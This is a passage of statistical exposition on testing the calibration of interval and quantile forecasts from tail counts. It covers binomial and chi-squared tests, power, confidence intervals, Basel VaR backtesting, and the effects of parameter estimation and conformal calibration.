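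The yellow zone starts at five exceptions because a correct model has five or fewer 95.88% of the time. The p-value for five exceptions is the probability of five *or more*. It includes the 6.7% probability of exactly five and comes to 10.8%, so five exceptions are not significant at the 5% level. The Basle Committee knew that accurate models would often land in the yellow zone and treats a result there as inconclusive. A test that rejects models with five or more exceptions has about twice the intended size. Kratz and colleagues likewise found that the one-sided test behind these rules rejected correct models too often with 250 outcomes.

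A commuter who cares only about arriving late could test only for a surplus in the upper tail, get a p-value of 0.042, and reject the forecast at the 5% level. But this test cannot detect a shortfall. If the upper tail were empty, the p-value would be 1, even if the forecast were so wide that the commuter left home half an hour early every day.

Valentin's one-sided test for overconfidence counts misses on both sides of a central interval together. For the 40 drives, it compares nine misses with an expected eight, giving an exact p-value of 0.41. "Testing for overconfidence" can therefore mean two different tests, and the tester has to decide whether a surplus of misses in one tail may offset a shortfall in the other.

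The tester must choose the direction before seeing the counts. Otherwise they will test for a surplus when they see a surplus and for a shortfall when they see a shortfall, with a 5% chance of a false rejection in each direction. In a large test set this doubles the size to 10%. With 40 outcomes the size rises only from 4.2% to 5.7%, because the lower rejection region contains just the count of zero. But the reported p-value is still too small. A commuter who had no direction in mind before noticing the eight late arrivals should report 0.084, not 0.042.

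### Testing both tails together

Testing each tail separately at 5% raises the chance of rejecting a correct forecast to 9.75% if the two tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction tests each tail at 2.5% instead. The chance that at least one of two events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so the correction keeps the overall chance of rejecting a correct forecast at or below 5%, however the two counts depend on each other. Valentin notes that the correction is needlessly strict when a tester checks many overlapping intervals, but it is only slightly too strict here. The tail counts are nearly independent, and two independent tests at 2.5% would reject a correct forecast 4.94% of the time.

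An equivalent method is to double the smaller of the two tails' p-values. With the doubled exact test, the smaller p-value is 0.084, so the corrected p-value is 0.17. With the score test, the corrected p-value is 0.07. A tester who had decided to look only for a surplus in either tail would double the one-sided exact p-value of 0.042 and get 0.084.

Bonferroni uses only the more extreme of the two tails. Pearson's chi-squared statistic combines all three bins by squaring each departure from the expected count, dividing by the expected count and adding up the results:

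X² = (1 − 4)²/4 + (31 − 32)²/32 + (8 − 4)²/4 = 2.25 + 0.03 + 4.00 = 6.28.

Only two of the three counts are free, so X² has approximately a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. The p-value is therefore exp(−X²/2), which is 0.043. Kratz and colleagues note that with two bins, one for the tail and one for everything else, Pearson's statistic is the square of the score statistic. Using three bins extends the same test to both tails.

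When both tails have the same nominal share p, Pearson's statistic splits exactly into two parts. Let D be the upper-tail count minus the lower-tail count, and T their total. Substituting these into the formula gives

X² = D²/(2np) + (T − 2np)²/(2np(1 − 2p)) = 49/8 + 1/6.4 = 6.13 + 0.16.

The denominators are the variances of D and T. The D part is large if the forecast is off centre, and the T part is large if the forecast is too narrow or too wide. For these drives, nearly all of the evidence comes from the imbalance between the tails. Tested alone, with one degree of freedom, the D part has a p-value of 0.013. The three-bin test gives a higher p-value because it also checks for a wrong width, and the drives show no sign of one.

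*The Properties of Some Goodness-of-Fit Tests* (Boero, Smith and Wallis, 2002) shows when such a split is valid and corrects an earlier claim that the components are independent for any choice of bins. If the nominal shares are symmetric, as with 10%, 80% and 10%, a tester can add the location and scale components and use two degrees of freedom. With a 5% lower tail and a 10% upper tail, D and T are correlated and the components no longer sum to the overall statistic. Weather forecasters use a similar split for rank histograms. According to its R documentation, the function *TestRankhist* reports one component for a slope and another for a U shape or hump, each with one degree of freedom.

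### The exact multinomial test

A common rule of thumb is to use Pearson's approximation only when every bin has an expected count of at least five, but each tail here has an expected count of four. One remedy is Nass's correction, which Kratz and colleagues use when they apply the test to several tail levels. It rescales the statistic and the degrees of freedom so that the approximating distribution has the right mean and variance. Here it multiplies X² by 0.951 and uses 1.90 degrees of freedom, which raises the p-value only to 0.046.

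With three bins there is no need to approximate. Forty outcomes can be divided among them in only 861 ways, and a correct forecast produces a lower, b central and c upper outcomes with probability

40!/(a! b! c!) · 0.1ᵃ · 0.8ᵇ · 0.1ᶜ.

An exact multinomial test adds up these probabilities over all the divisions that are at least as extreme as the observed one. Resin (2023), in *Model Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, compares three ways of deciding what counts as extreme: a large Pearson statistic, a large likelihood ratio, or a low probability under the null hypothesis. For one lower, 31 central and eight upper outcomes, they give different answers:

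| How the test ranks the 861 divisions | Exact p-value | Chi-squared approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson's statistic | 0.043 | 0.043 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.054 | 0.042 |
| Probability under a correct forecast | 0.057 | – |

Pearson's approximation is accurate here despite the small expected counts. A test that rejects when X² exceeds 5.99, the usual 5% cut-off, has an actual size of 5.1%. The likelihood ratio approximation is less accurate and moves the result to the other side of 5%.

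The three exact p-values differ because they are based on different rankings of the possible results. If the lower tail were empty and the upper tail held its expected four, Pearson's statistic would be 4.5, less extreme than the observed 6.28, but the likelihood-ratio statistic would be 8.5, more extreme than the observed 6.3. The likelihood ratio penalises empty bins heavily, so its p-value includes many divisions that Pearson's leaves out.

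None of the three is the most powerful against every wrong forecast. Resin compared them for 50 outcomes in three categories, and the most powerful one depended on the true probabilities. With nominal shares of 10%, 70% and 20%, Pearson's test also had the largest bias of the three, meaning it was slightly less likely to reject some incorrect forecasts than the correct one. Ranking by probability is a sensible choice for a tester with no particular fault in mind. But the tester has to choose before seeing the data, since here the choice decides whether the result is significant at 5%.

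### Comparing the tails with each other

If the suspected fault is a shift, the tester can compare the two tail counts. When both tails have the same nominal share and the forecast is correct, an outcome that falls in a tail is equally likely to be in either one. Given that nine drives fell in the tails, the number in the upper tail then has a binomial distribution with n = 9 and p = 1/2. The probability of eight or nine is (9 + 1)/512, or 2.0%. The distribution is symmetric, so all three of Fay's definitions give a two-sided p-value of 0.039.

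Fay describes this calculation for paired data, where it is the exact version of McNemar's test. If only one twin in each pair gets a treatment, only the pairs with different results provide evidence about the treatment. Central outcomes likewise provide no evidence about which tail is fuller. McNemar's approximate statistic is (8 − 1)²/(8 + 1) = 5.44, with a p-value of 0.020. The D part of Pearson's statistic is the same except that it divides by the expected number of tail outcomes, eight, instead of the observed nine.

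Because the comparison uses the observed number of tail outcomes, it doesn't require the nominal 10% to be right, only that the two tails be equally likely. A symmetric forecast that is much too narrow but correctly centred will usually pass. A rejection suggests a shift or the wrong skewness. If the nominal tail shares differ, the binomial probability is the upper tail's fraction of their total instead of one half. For a 5% lower tail and a 10% upper tail, it is two thirds. The comparison also needs enough tail outcomes. With only five, the two-sided p-value is 0.06 even if all of them are in one tail.

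### Why the tests disagree

To make the differences between the tests easier to see, the last column below supposes that the lower tail also held eight drives, leaving 24 in the centre. All the tests are exact except Pearson's, and the two-sided tests of a single bin double the smaller one-sided p-value.

| Question | Test | 1 lower, 8 upper | 8 lower, 8 upper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the upper-tail share above 10%? | One-sided binomial | 0.042 | 0.042 |
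| Does the upper-tail share differ from 10%? | Two-sided binomial | 0.084 | 0.084 |
| Does either tail share differ from 10%? | Two binomial tests with Bonferroni | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Does the central share differ from 80%? | Two-sided binomial | 0.81 | 0.006 |
| Is any of the three shares wrong? | Pearson, three bins | 0.043 | 0.007 |
| Are the two tails unequally full? | Tail against tail | 0.039 | 1.00 |

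Seven extra drives in the lower tail make the forecast look much too narrow, but the Bonferroni p-value stays the same because it depends only on the more extreme tail, and both are now equally extreme. Pearson's statistic adds up the departures in all the bins, so its test can reject even when neither tail would be strong evidence alone. The tail comparison had the lowest p-value of the tests on the original data, but its p-value is now 1 because equal tail counts are no evidence of a shift.

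If the tester has no particular fault in mind, the three-bin test is the best default because it can detect both a shift and a wrong width. *Chi-squared tests of interval and density forecasts* takes a similar approach. It recasts likelihood-ratio tests of interval forecasts as Pearson tests, then splits the statistic to show where the misfit lies. The tail comparison is better if the tester suspected a shift from the start, and the one-sided test is better if only late arrivals matter. Running all six tests and reporting only the 0.039 would repeat the mistake of choosing a cut-off after seeing the PIT values.

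## What a small test set can and cannot show

A tail count is a whole number, and in a small test set only a few values are likely. With 20 outcomes and a 5% tail, if the forecast is correct, the tail contains no outcomes 36% of the time, one 38% of the time and two 19% of the time. A test set this small provides very little evidence about calibration in the tail, whichever test one uses.

### When an empty tail is evidence

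An empty tail suggests that the forecast is too wide only if a correct forecast would rarely leave that tail empty. If the outcomes are independent, a correct forecast leaves it empty with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The last two columns give the smallest test set in which an empty tail is significant at 5%, first with a one-sided test for a shortfall and then with the doubled exact test.

| Nominal share | Chance of an empty tail, 20 outcomes | Chance of an empty tail, 40 outcomes | Outcomes needed, one-sided | Outcomes needed, two-sided |
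|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 1.5% | 29 | 36 |
| 5% | 36% | 13% | 59 | 72 |
| 1% | 82% | 67% | 299 | 368 |

In all three rows, the one-sided test needs an expected count of about three, because (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small, and e⁻³ is 5.0%. A bank with a 1% value at risk expects only 2.5 exceptions in a year of 250 trading days, so even a year with none is not significant evidence that its risk estimates are too high.

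### Why the size of a test jumps

With a small test set, a tester usually cannot set the chance of rejecting a correct forecast to exactly 5%. With 20 outcomes and a 5% tail, that chance is 7.5% if the test rejects when three or more outcomes fall in the tail and 1.6% if it requires four or more, and no cut-off gives a value in between.

The size also jumps as the test set grows. With 41 drives and a 10% tail, a one-sided test that rejects when eight or more drives fall in the tail has a size of 4.8%. With 42 drives the same cut-off has a size of 5.4%, so a tester who wants at most 5% must move to nine, and the size drops to 2.1%. If the true tail share is 20%, power drops from 59% with 41 drives to 47% with 42. Power drops because the stricter cut-off makes false rejections rarer than the tester asked for, not because the extra drive removes any information.

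Chi-squared approximations ignore these jumps because they treat the standardised count as normal, and therefore as continuous and symmetric. When the expected count is 2.5, the observed count cannot fall more than 1.6 standard deviations below the mean, but it can rise much further above the mean. *Coverage-adjusted confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2012) warns that discreteness and skewness can cause substantial errors for small shares even when n is large.

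With 250 outcomes and a 1% tail, the chi-squared approximation in Kupiec's test gives an empty tail a p-value of 0.025, although a correct forecast leaves the tail empty 8.1% of the time. At the 5% level, the test rejects a forecast with zero exceptions or with seven or more, so it rejects a correct forecast 9.5% of the time. At the same level, the score test rejects only at six or more exceptions, so it rejects a correct forecast 4.1% of the time and can never reject a forecast for having too few exceptions.

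Kaszyński, Kamiński and Pankratz (2020), in *Assessment of the size of VaR backtests for small samples*, examined 13 tests of value at risk (VaR). They simulated 10,000 series of exceptions from a correct model for each of three lengths (250, 500 and 1,000 days) and compared how often each test rejected the model with how often it should have. With 250 days and a 1% tail, Kupiec's test could produce only three different p-values between 0.01 and 0.1, and the score test only one. Over that range of significance levels, the rejection rate of Kupiec's test was off by an average of four percentage points with 250 days and one percentage point with 500.

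Tests that use the time between exceptions can give many more distinct p-values, but this does not make them better at finding bad forecasts. Kupiec's other test, which uses only the time until the first exception, was one of the most accurate in size, but Kaszyński and colleagues note its low power. They recommend simulating a test's distribution under a correct forecast instead of relying on the chi-squared formula. For a single tail count, simulation is unnecessary because the binomial probabilities are exact, but neither method removes the jumps between possible p-values.

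### How often a small test set catches a bad forecast

Suppose the commuter decided in advance to test 40 drives for a surplus in the upper tail, rejecting at eight or more. The power depends on the true share of drives in that tail:

| True tail share | Chance of eight or more |
|---|---|
| 10% (correct forecast) | 4% |
| 15% | 24% |
| 20% | 56% |
| 25% | 82% |

If late drives were twice as common as the forecast implies, the forecast would still pass 44% of the time. A forecast that is too wide is even harder to detect. A one-sided test for too few drives in a tail can reject only if the tail is empty, and a forecast that puts 5% of drives in a nominal 10% tail leaves it empty only 13% of the time.

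A normal approximation gives the number of outcomes needed for a chosen power. Let p₀ be the nominal share, p₁ the true share and zα the normal quantile for the test's size, 1.645 for a one-sided 5% test. The test rejects when the count exceeds np₀ + zα√(np₀(1 − p₀)). For 80% power, this cut-off must lie zβ = 0.842 standard deviations below the count's true mean, np₁:

np₀ + zα√(np₀(1 − p₀)) = np₁ − zβ√(np₁(1 − p₁)).

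Solving for n gives

n = [(zα√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + zβ√(p₁(1 − p₁)))/(p₁ − p₀)]².

Detecting a doubling from 10% to 20% requires n = [(1.645 × 0.3 + 0.842 × 0.4)/0.1]² = 69. The same formula applies to a halving, where the test is for a shortfall, because squaring removes the sign of p₁ − p₀.

| True share compared with nominal | 10% tail | 5% tail | 1% tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tripled | 20 | 44 | 240 |
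| Doubled | 70 | 150 | 790 |
| One and a half times | 250 | 540 | 2,800 |
| Halved | 180 | 380 | 2,000 |

The power to detect a miscalibrated tail depends more on the number of outcomes expected in that tail than on the total number of outcomes. Detecting that the true share is double the nominal share takes an expected count of seven or eight, whatever the nominal share. Detecting that it is half the nominal share takes about two and a half times as many outcomes, because the difference in percentage points is half as large.

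These figures are slightly optimistic because the formula ignores the jumps. With 70 outcomes and a 10% tail, the exact test can reject only when 12 or more outcomes fall in the tail, and it has 77% power. Its power first reaches 80% with 78 outcomes. The figures also assume that outcomes are independent. Outcomes that move together carry less information than the same number of independent ones.

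### Confidence intervals for the tail share

A p-value measures only how compatible the count is with the nominal tail share. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true shares compatible with the count. Intervals computed this way should contain the true share in 95% of repeated test sets.

The Clopper–Pearson interval comes from the exact binomial test. For eight drives out of 40, its lower limit is the share at which eight or more would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper limit is the share at which eight or fewer would have that probability. Software computes these limits as the 2.5% quantile of a Beta(8, 33) distribution and the 97.5% quantile of a Beta(9, 32) distribution.

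The Wilson interval contains every share that the score test would not reject. Solving the resulting quadratic equation gives its limits for a count X:

[X + z²/2 ± z√(X(n − X)/n + z²/4)]/(n + z²), with z = 1.96.

| Bin | Nominal share | Observed share | Clopper–Pearson | Wilson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower tail | 10% | 2.5% | 0.1% to 13.2% | 0.4% to 12.9% |
| Central | 80% | 77.5% | 61.5% to 89.2% | 62.5% to 87.7% |
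| Upper tail | 10% | 20% | 9.1% to 35.6% | 10.5% to 34.8% |

For the upper tail, one interval includes the nominal share of 10% and the other excludes it, just as the exact and score tests gave different results. The difference matters little in practice, because both intervals include shares near 10% and shares more than three times as high.

*Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2021) describes the trade-off between Clopper–Pearson and Wilson intervals. Clopper–Pearson intervals contain the true share more often than the stated 95% for almost every true share, so they are wider than necessary. Wilson intervals are shorter on average, but their coverage sometimes falls below 95%. With 40 outcomes and a true share of 10%, Clopper–Pearson intervals contain the true share 97.0% of the time and Wilson intervals 94.3%.

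Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, recommend Wilson's interval or one based on a Bayesian prior for small samples. They found that the standard Wald interval, the observed share plus or minus 1.96 estimated standard errors, has erratic coverage even in cases that textbooks describe as safe. For the one drive in the lower tail, the Wald interval runs from −2.3% to 7.3%, which includes impossible negative values and excludes 10%.

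### Why passing is weak evidence of calibration

In the one-sided test of 40 drives, a correct forecast passes 95.8% of the time, and a forecast with twice the nominal share of outcomes in its upper tail passes 43.7% of the time. A pass is thus 2.2 times as likely under the correct forecast as under the other. If the two were equally plausible beforehand, a pass raises the probability of the correct one from 50% to 69%. If the alternative instead has a true tail share of 15%, a pass raises that probability from 50% to only 56%.

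The confidence interval shows the same thing without using prior probabilities. If five of the 40 drives had fallen in the upper tail, every test in the previous section would have passed that tail, but the Clopper–Pearson interval would run from 4.2% to 26.8%. The true share could therefore be less than half the nominal share or more than twice as high. Reporting the interval with the test result shows readers how much miscalibration the test could have missed.

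### The Basel traffic-light rule

Bank supervisors face this problem with even smaller expected counts. Their three zones, based on the number of exceptions in 250 days, are a response to it. The Basle Committee listed the probability of each count for a correct model and for four models with too many exceptions. Adding up its figures by zone gives:

| True exception rate | Green (0–4) | Yellow (5–9) | Red (10 or more) |
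|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (correct model) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 4% | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A single cut-off would not work well. Rejecting models with five or more exceptions wrongly rejects 10.8% of correct models and wrongly accepts 12.8% of those with a 3% exception rate. Raising the cut-off to seven reduces the first error to 1.4% but increases the second to 37.5%. The Committee therefore kept the red zone for counts that a correct model almost never produces, and left supervisors to look for other evidence when a count fell in the yellow zone. Still, a model with twice the stated exception rate has a 44% chance of landing in the green zone.

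An exception rate of 3% instead of 1% can leave a bank short of capital. If losses are normal, the 99th percentile is 2.33 standard deviations from the mean and the 97th is 1.88, so a bank that reports the 97th percentile as the 99th holds about 20% too little capital. Campbell calculates a shortfall of 27% for a Student t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails.

Campbell also cites Kupiec's result that a threshold of eight exceptions in a year detects such a bank only 65% of the time. The threshold appears to be a slip, because over the 255 days in Campbell's example, the chance of seven or more exceptions is 65% and the chance of eight or more is 50%. Two years of data raise the detection rate to roughly 90%, but the supervisor has to wait longer for a result.

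The current version of the rule, in the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, keeps the same zones but calls the middle one amber. It multiplies a bank's risk measure by 1.50 in the green zone, by 1.70 at five exceptions and by 2.00 in the red zone. The step from 1.50 to 1.70 is a 13% increase. The reasoning is that five exceptions in 250 days imply 98% coverage, and the 99th percentile of a normal distribution is about 13% higher than the 98th. But the Clopper–Pearson interval for that exception rate runs from 0.7% to 4.6%, so the correction may be much too small or unnecessary.

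For other sample sizes, amber still starts at the number of exceptions at which a correct model's chance of producing that many or fewer reaches 95%, and red starts where that chance reaches 99.99%. For 40 drives and a 10% tail, amber would run from seven to 11 exceptions, so the commuter's eight late drives would be inconclusive.

A year with almost no exceptions can even be more common under a worse model. Argyropoulos and Panopoulou (2019), in *Backtesting VaR and ES under the magnifying glass*, simulated daily returns whose volatility changed over time. A model of the right form had zero or one exception in over 25% of one-year test sets. Historical simulation, which bases its forecast on the previous 250 days and so reacts late to changes in volatility, had zero or one in more than 40%. This is probably because its exceptions cluster in turbulent periods, leaving almost none in calm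 years. Argyropoulos and Panopoulou recommend testing over two years instead of one.

### Experts who give only a few intervals

Tests of human experts often use even fewer outcomes. Researchers ask each expert for intervals on questions with known answers and count how many contain the answer. *Are Experts Well-Calibrated?* (Dharmarathne, Hanea and Robinson, 2022) says that most applications use fewer than 20 questions.

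A common approach is to compare the observed share directly with the stated one. If the two must match exactly, this method gets worse with more data. An expert with 90% intervals then counts as calibrated only if exactly 90% of them contain the answer. For a perfectly calibrated expert, this happens 39% of the time with ten questions but only 13% of the time with 100, because the count can take more values.

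Dharmarathne and colleagues instead propose an equivalence test, whose null hypothesis is that the expert is *not* calibrated, meaning that the true coverage of their 90% intervals is at most 85% or at least 95%. The expert passes only if the number of intervals containing the answer would be unlikely at every coverage that low or that high. This avoids passing experts merely for lack of evidence against them, but it takes far more questions than anyone asks. With 80 questions or fewer, no count is enough to pass outright, and at best the result depends on a random draw. With 100, exactly 91 intervals must contain the answer to pass without a draw. With 250, the count must be between 223 and 231, which a perfectly calibrated expert achieves 63% of the time.

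They also applied the test to real experts. In a study of nuclear waste disposal in Japan, 21 experts gave 90% intervals for 16 questions. The best two experts' intervals contained the answer 14 and 12 times. The first expert's result was on the boundary and failed after a random draw, and the second expert's failed outright. But an ordinary one-sided binomial test wouldn't have rejected the second expert, since a calibrated expert gets 12 or fewer right 6.8% of the time. Sixteen questions are too few to show whether this expert was calibrated or overconfident.

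### When the test set is very large

With enough outcomes, the opposite problem arises, and tests reject forecasts for errors too small to matter. Suppose the commuter's forecast has a standard deviation of 5 minutes and the true one is 5.05. The forecast's 90% quantile is about four seconds too low, and 10.2% of drives exceed it instead of 10%. With 1,000 drives, the average score statistic would be 0.24, far too small to reject the forecast. With 100,000 it would be 2.4, and with a million 7.5. Valentin shows that a test of the variance is even more sensitive. If the true standard deviation is larger than the forecast one by a small fraction ε, its statistic grows as ε√(2n).

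His remedy is a tolerance band. The tester decides in advance how large an error in coverage is acceptable, typically one to five percentage points, and rejects only if the count would be surprising for every tail share within that margin. For a 10% tail with a margin of two points, the upper cut-off comes from a binomial distribution with a probability of 12%, and the lower cut-off from one with a probability of 8%.

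A test with a tolerance band still passes the forecast unless the data show that the true tail share lies outside the band, so with few outcomes it is even easier to pass than a test without one. An equivalence test with the same margin passes the forecast only if the data rule out both 8% and 12%. A simple version runs a one-sided 5% test against each limit. The table shows which observed tail shares pass each kind of test, using normal approximations for the two larger test sets.

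| Outcomes | Ordinary test | Tolerance band | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2.5% to 20% | 0% to 22.5% | None |
| 1,000 | 8.1% to 11.9% | 6.3% to 14.0% | 9.4% to 10.3% |
| 100,000 | 9.8% to 10.2% | 7.8% to 12.2% | 8.1% to 11.8% |

As the test set grows, the range of shares that the ordinary test accepts narrows toward 10%. The tolerance band's range narrows toward the chosen margin and the equivalence test's range widens toward it, so these two nearly agree with 100,000 outcomes. With 40, the tolerance band accepts almost any share and the equivalence test accepts none. By the same approximation, the equivalence test needs about 600 outcomes before any count can pass, and about 1,900 before a forecast with a true share of exactly 10% passes 80% of the time.

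The margin should depend on the size of the tail. A margin of five percentage points may be reasonable for an interval with 90% coverage, but around a 1% tail it would allow up to six times the stated number of exceptions. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) argues for defining margins of error relative to the proportion itself. For example, a bank might accept up to one and a half times its nominal exception rate, while a commuter could base the margin on how many late arrivals a month are tolerable.

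## Expected tail counts when the parameters were estimated

The expected counts so far assume known parameters, but many forecasters estimate the parameters from a training set and treat the estimates as the true values. Tian, Nordman and Meeker (2020), in *Methods to Compute Prediction Intervals*, call this the plug-in method and note that its coverage typically differs from the nominal level because it ignores the error in the estimates. Even if the assumed distribution family is right, more new outcomes than expected usually fall in the tails.

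### Why estimation errors do not cancel

Suppose a commuter's drive times follow a normal distribution with a mean of 30 minutes and a standard deviation of 5, so the true 90% quantile is 36.4 minutes. The commuter estimates this quantile as 34.9 minutes from one training set and 37.9 from another, so the two errors of 1.5 minutes average to zero. But 16.3% of new drives exceed the lower estimate and 5.7% exceed the higher one, an average of 11.0% instead of 10%. The average is above 10% because the density is higher closer to the mean, so lowering the cut-off by 1.5 minutes adds more drives to the tail than raising it by 1.5 minutes removes.

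For the normal distribution, the average has an exact formula. Let X̄ and s be the mean and standard deviation of m independent training drives, with m − 1 as the divisor in s², and let Y be a new drive. The difference Y − X̄ has variance σ² + σ²/m, because the new drive and the estimated mean both vary. Dividing the difference by its estimated standard deviation gives

T = (Y − X̄)/(s√(1 + 1/m)),

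which has a Student t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. The new drive exceeds the plug-in quantile X̄ + zs exactly when T exceeds z/√(1 + 1/m), so

P(Y > X̄ + zs) = P(t with m − 1 degrees of freedom > z/√(1 + 1/m)).

By symmetry, the lower tail receives the same share.

| Training observations | Nominal 10% | Nominal 5% | Nominal 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.6% | 7.6% | 2.7% |
| 20 | 11.3% | 6.2% | 1.8% |
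| 50 | 10.5% | 5.5% | 1.3% |
| 100 | 10.3% | 5.2% | 1.1% |

With ten training drives, the expected count in each 10% tail of a 40-drive test set is 5.1 instead of 4. The excess roughly halves when the training set doubles. Tian and colleagues state the general result that, under regularity conditions, the plug-in method's coverage error is of order 1/m, where m is the training set size.

Expanding the tail probability around the true parameters shows where the excess comes from. If φ(z) is the standard normal density at z, the excess is approximately

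φ(z) · z(z² + 3)/(4m).

The error in the mean contributes 2 of the z² + 3, and the error in the standard deviation contributes the other z² + 1. The standard deviation's share of the excess therefore grows further out in the tail, from 57% in a 10% tail to 76% in a 1% tail.

Some common choices make the excess larger. Maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the training data most probable, divides by m instead of m − 1 when estimating the variance. With ten drives, this raises the share in a nominal 10% tail from 12.6% to 13.8%. Extrapolating a trend raises it more. Tokdar derives the coverage of plug-in intervals for linear regression in the lecture notes *Prediction* and proves that it is always below the nominal level. The regression formula replaces 1/m with a term that grows as the new case gets further from the centre of the training data. If the commuter fits a straight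 line to ten weekly drive times and forecasts the eleventh, 16.0% of outcomes fall in each nominal 10% tail.

Estimation error can inflate one tail without inflating the other. For an exponential distribution, a standard model for waiting times, fitted to m = 10 observations, 12.6% of new outcomes fall in the plug-in upper 10% tail and 9.95% fall in the lower 10% tail. A tester who sees a surplus only in the upper tail could wrongly conclude that the forecast is too low.

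### The Student t predictive distribution

The variable T has the same distribution whatever the true mean and standard deviation are, so a forecaster can use it to set cut-offs that restore the nominal share. The upper cut-off is

X̄ + t · s√(1 + 1/m),

where t is the matching quantile of the Student t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. With ten training drives, the upper 10% tail starts 1.45 estimated standard deviations above the mean instead of 1.28, and the upper 1% tail starts at 2.96 instead of 2.33. New drives then exceed these cut-offs 10% and 1% of the time, averaged over training sets.

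Barndorff-Nielsen and Cox point out in *Prediction and asymptotics* that this predictive distribution belongs to a family related to that of the outcomes, but with more dispersion. The drive times are still normally distributed, and the predictive distribution has heavier tails because the commuter is uncertain which normal distribution they follow. Tian and colleagues trace the interval to Ronald Fisher in 1935, and the term "prediction interval" to a 1953 paper by Proschan that derived the same formula.

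Changing the distribution also changes the PIT values. If the commuter estimated the mean of 30 and standard deviation of 5 from ten drives, the 38-minute drive has a PIT value of 0.919 under the Student t distribution instead of 0.945.

Most distribution families have no such exact formula. Tian and colleagues describe a four-step bootstrap method, due to Beran, that reduces the coverage error from order 1/m to order 1/m².

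1. Simulate a new training set of size m from the fitted distribution, and refit the model to it.
2. Draw a new outcome from the original fitted distribution, and compute its PIT value under the refitted one.
3. Repeat many times, and find the 90% quantile of these PIT values.
4. Use that number, instead of 0.90, as the level of the fitted quantile that serves as the upper cut-off.

For a normal distribution fitted to ten observations, the number from the third step is about 0.927. The fitted 92.7% quantile is 1.45 estimated standard deviations above the mean, the same cut-off that the Student t formula gives.

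### One fitted model, one shared error

If the commuter fits the model once and uses it for the whole test set, correcting the expected count is not enough, because all 40 forecasts share the same estimation error. If the estimated standard deviation is too small, for example, each of the 40 drives is more likely to fall in a tail.

Let π be the true tail share of the distribution the commuter actually fitted. Given that fit, the tail count X is binomial with probability π. Across possible training sets, π varies around its average p̄, and the variance of the count is

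Var(X) = np̄(1 − p̄) + n(n − 1)Var(π).

The second term grows with the square of n. When a plug-in normal distribution is fitted to ten drives, the true share in a nominal 10% tail averages 12.6%, and its standard deviation across training sets is 8.5 percentage points. With 40 test drives, the standard deviation of the tail count is 4.0, compared with 1.9 for a forecast with known parameters.

This makes the eight drives in the upper tail less surprising. If the commuter knew the parameters, the probability of eight or more would be 4.2%. With the right family and ten training drives, the probability is 12.5% after raising the tail share to 12.6%, and 23% after also allowing for the shared error. Student t cut-offs bring the average share back to 10%, but the standard deviation of the count is still 3.6.

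The remedy for this variation is a larger training set or several separate fits. A larger test set only makes the estimate of one fit's tail share more precise, and that share may be 4% or 25%.

The same effect appears in conformal prediction, which assumes no distributional family. In its simplest form, a forecaster sorts the absolute errors of a model's point predictions on a calibration set that was not used for training, then uses one of the larger errors as the half-width of all future intervals. With 100 calibration errors and a nominal coverage of 90%, the half-width is the 91st smallest error. The method guarantees at least 90% coverage, but only on average over calibration sets.

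*Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) examines how much a single predictor's coverage can differ from that average. If the errors have a continuous distribution, their PIT values are uniform, so the PIT value of the 91st smallest of 100 errors has a Beta(91, 10) distribution. This value is the true coverage of the intervals. Its mean is 90.1%, but the paper reports that around 46% of predictors cover less than 90% of outcomes, and around 10% cover less than 86%.

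One proposal is to guarantee a minimum coverage for most calibration sets instead of an average over all of them. To be 95% sure that the intervals cover at least 90% of outcomes, a forecaster with 100 calibration errors would have to use the 96th smallest. This makes the intervals wider, and they cover 95% of outcomes on average.

A finite test set adds binomial variation to the variation from the finite calibration set. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues account for the binomial part with a Clopper–Pearson interval around the measured coverage. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) combines both sources in a beta-binomial distribution, a binomial whose probability is drawn from a beta distribution. With 100 calibration errors and 100 test outcomes, the measured coverage has a standard deviation of 4.2 percentage points. A binomial calculation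 gives 3.0, which understates the variance by almost half.

The same formula helps find programming errors. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) suggests repeating the whole experiment many times and comparing the average coverage with what the beta-binomial distribution predicts. A clear mismatch probably means the implementation has an error.

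### Why training data flatter the fit

The opposite bias appears if the commuter checks the forecast on the same drives used to fit it. Each drive pulls the estimated mean towards itself, as in the earlier example with a known standard deviation. Here, an extreme drive also increases the estimated standard deviation, which makes the drive look even less extreme.

There is even a limit on how extreme a training observation can look. Suppose one observation lies a distance d above the training mean. The deviations of the other m − 1 must then add up to −d, and the sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal, which makes it d²/(m − 1). Since (m − 1)s² is the sum of all the squared deviations,

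(m − 1)s² ≥ d² + d²/(m − 1) = d² · m/(m − 1),

and therefore d/s ≤ (m − 1)/√m. With ten observations, no standardised value can exceed 2.85. With seven, the limit is 2.27, while a 1% tail starts at 2.33, so both 1% tails are always empty.

The next table compares the two checks for a plug-in normal distribution fitted to ten drives.

| Nominal share of each tail | Share of the ten training drives | Share of new drives |
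|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.6% | 12.6% |
| 5% | 4.0% | 7.6% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 2.7% |

In the check on the training drives, the 1% tails look five times too wide, but they contain almost three times their nominal share of new drives.

Tail counts on training data also vary too little, because the model was fitted to the same data. In a large sample from a normal distribution, the variance of the count in a 10% tail is only 38% of the binomial variance. A two-sided binomial test at the 5% level would reject a correct model only about once in 700 tries, and it would also miss many wrong models. *Specification Tests in Parametric Value-at-Risk Models*, by Escanciano and Olmo, develops checks on training data that allow for the estimated parameters and so reject correct models at the intended rate.

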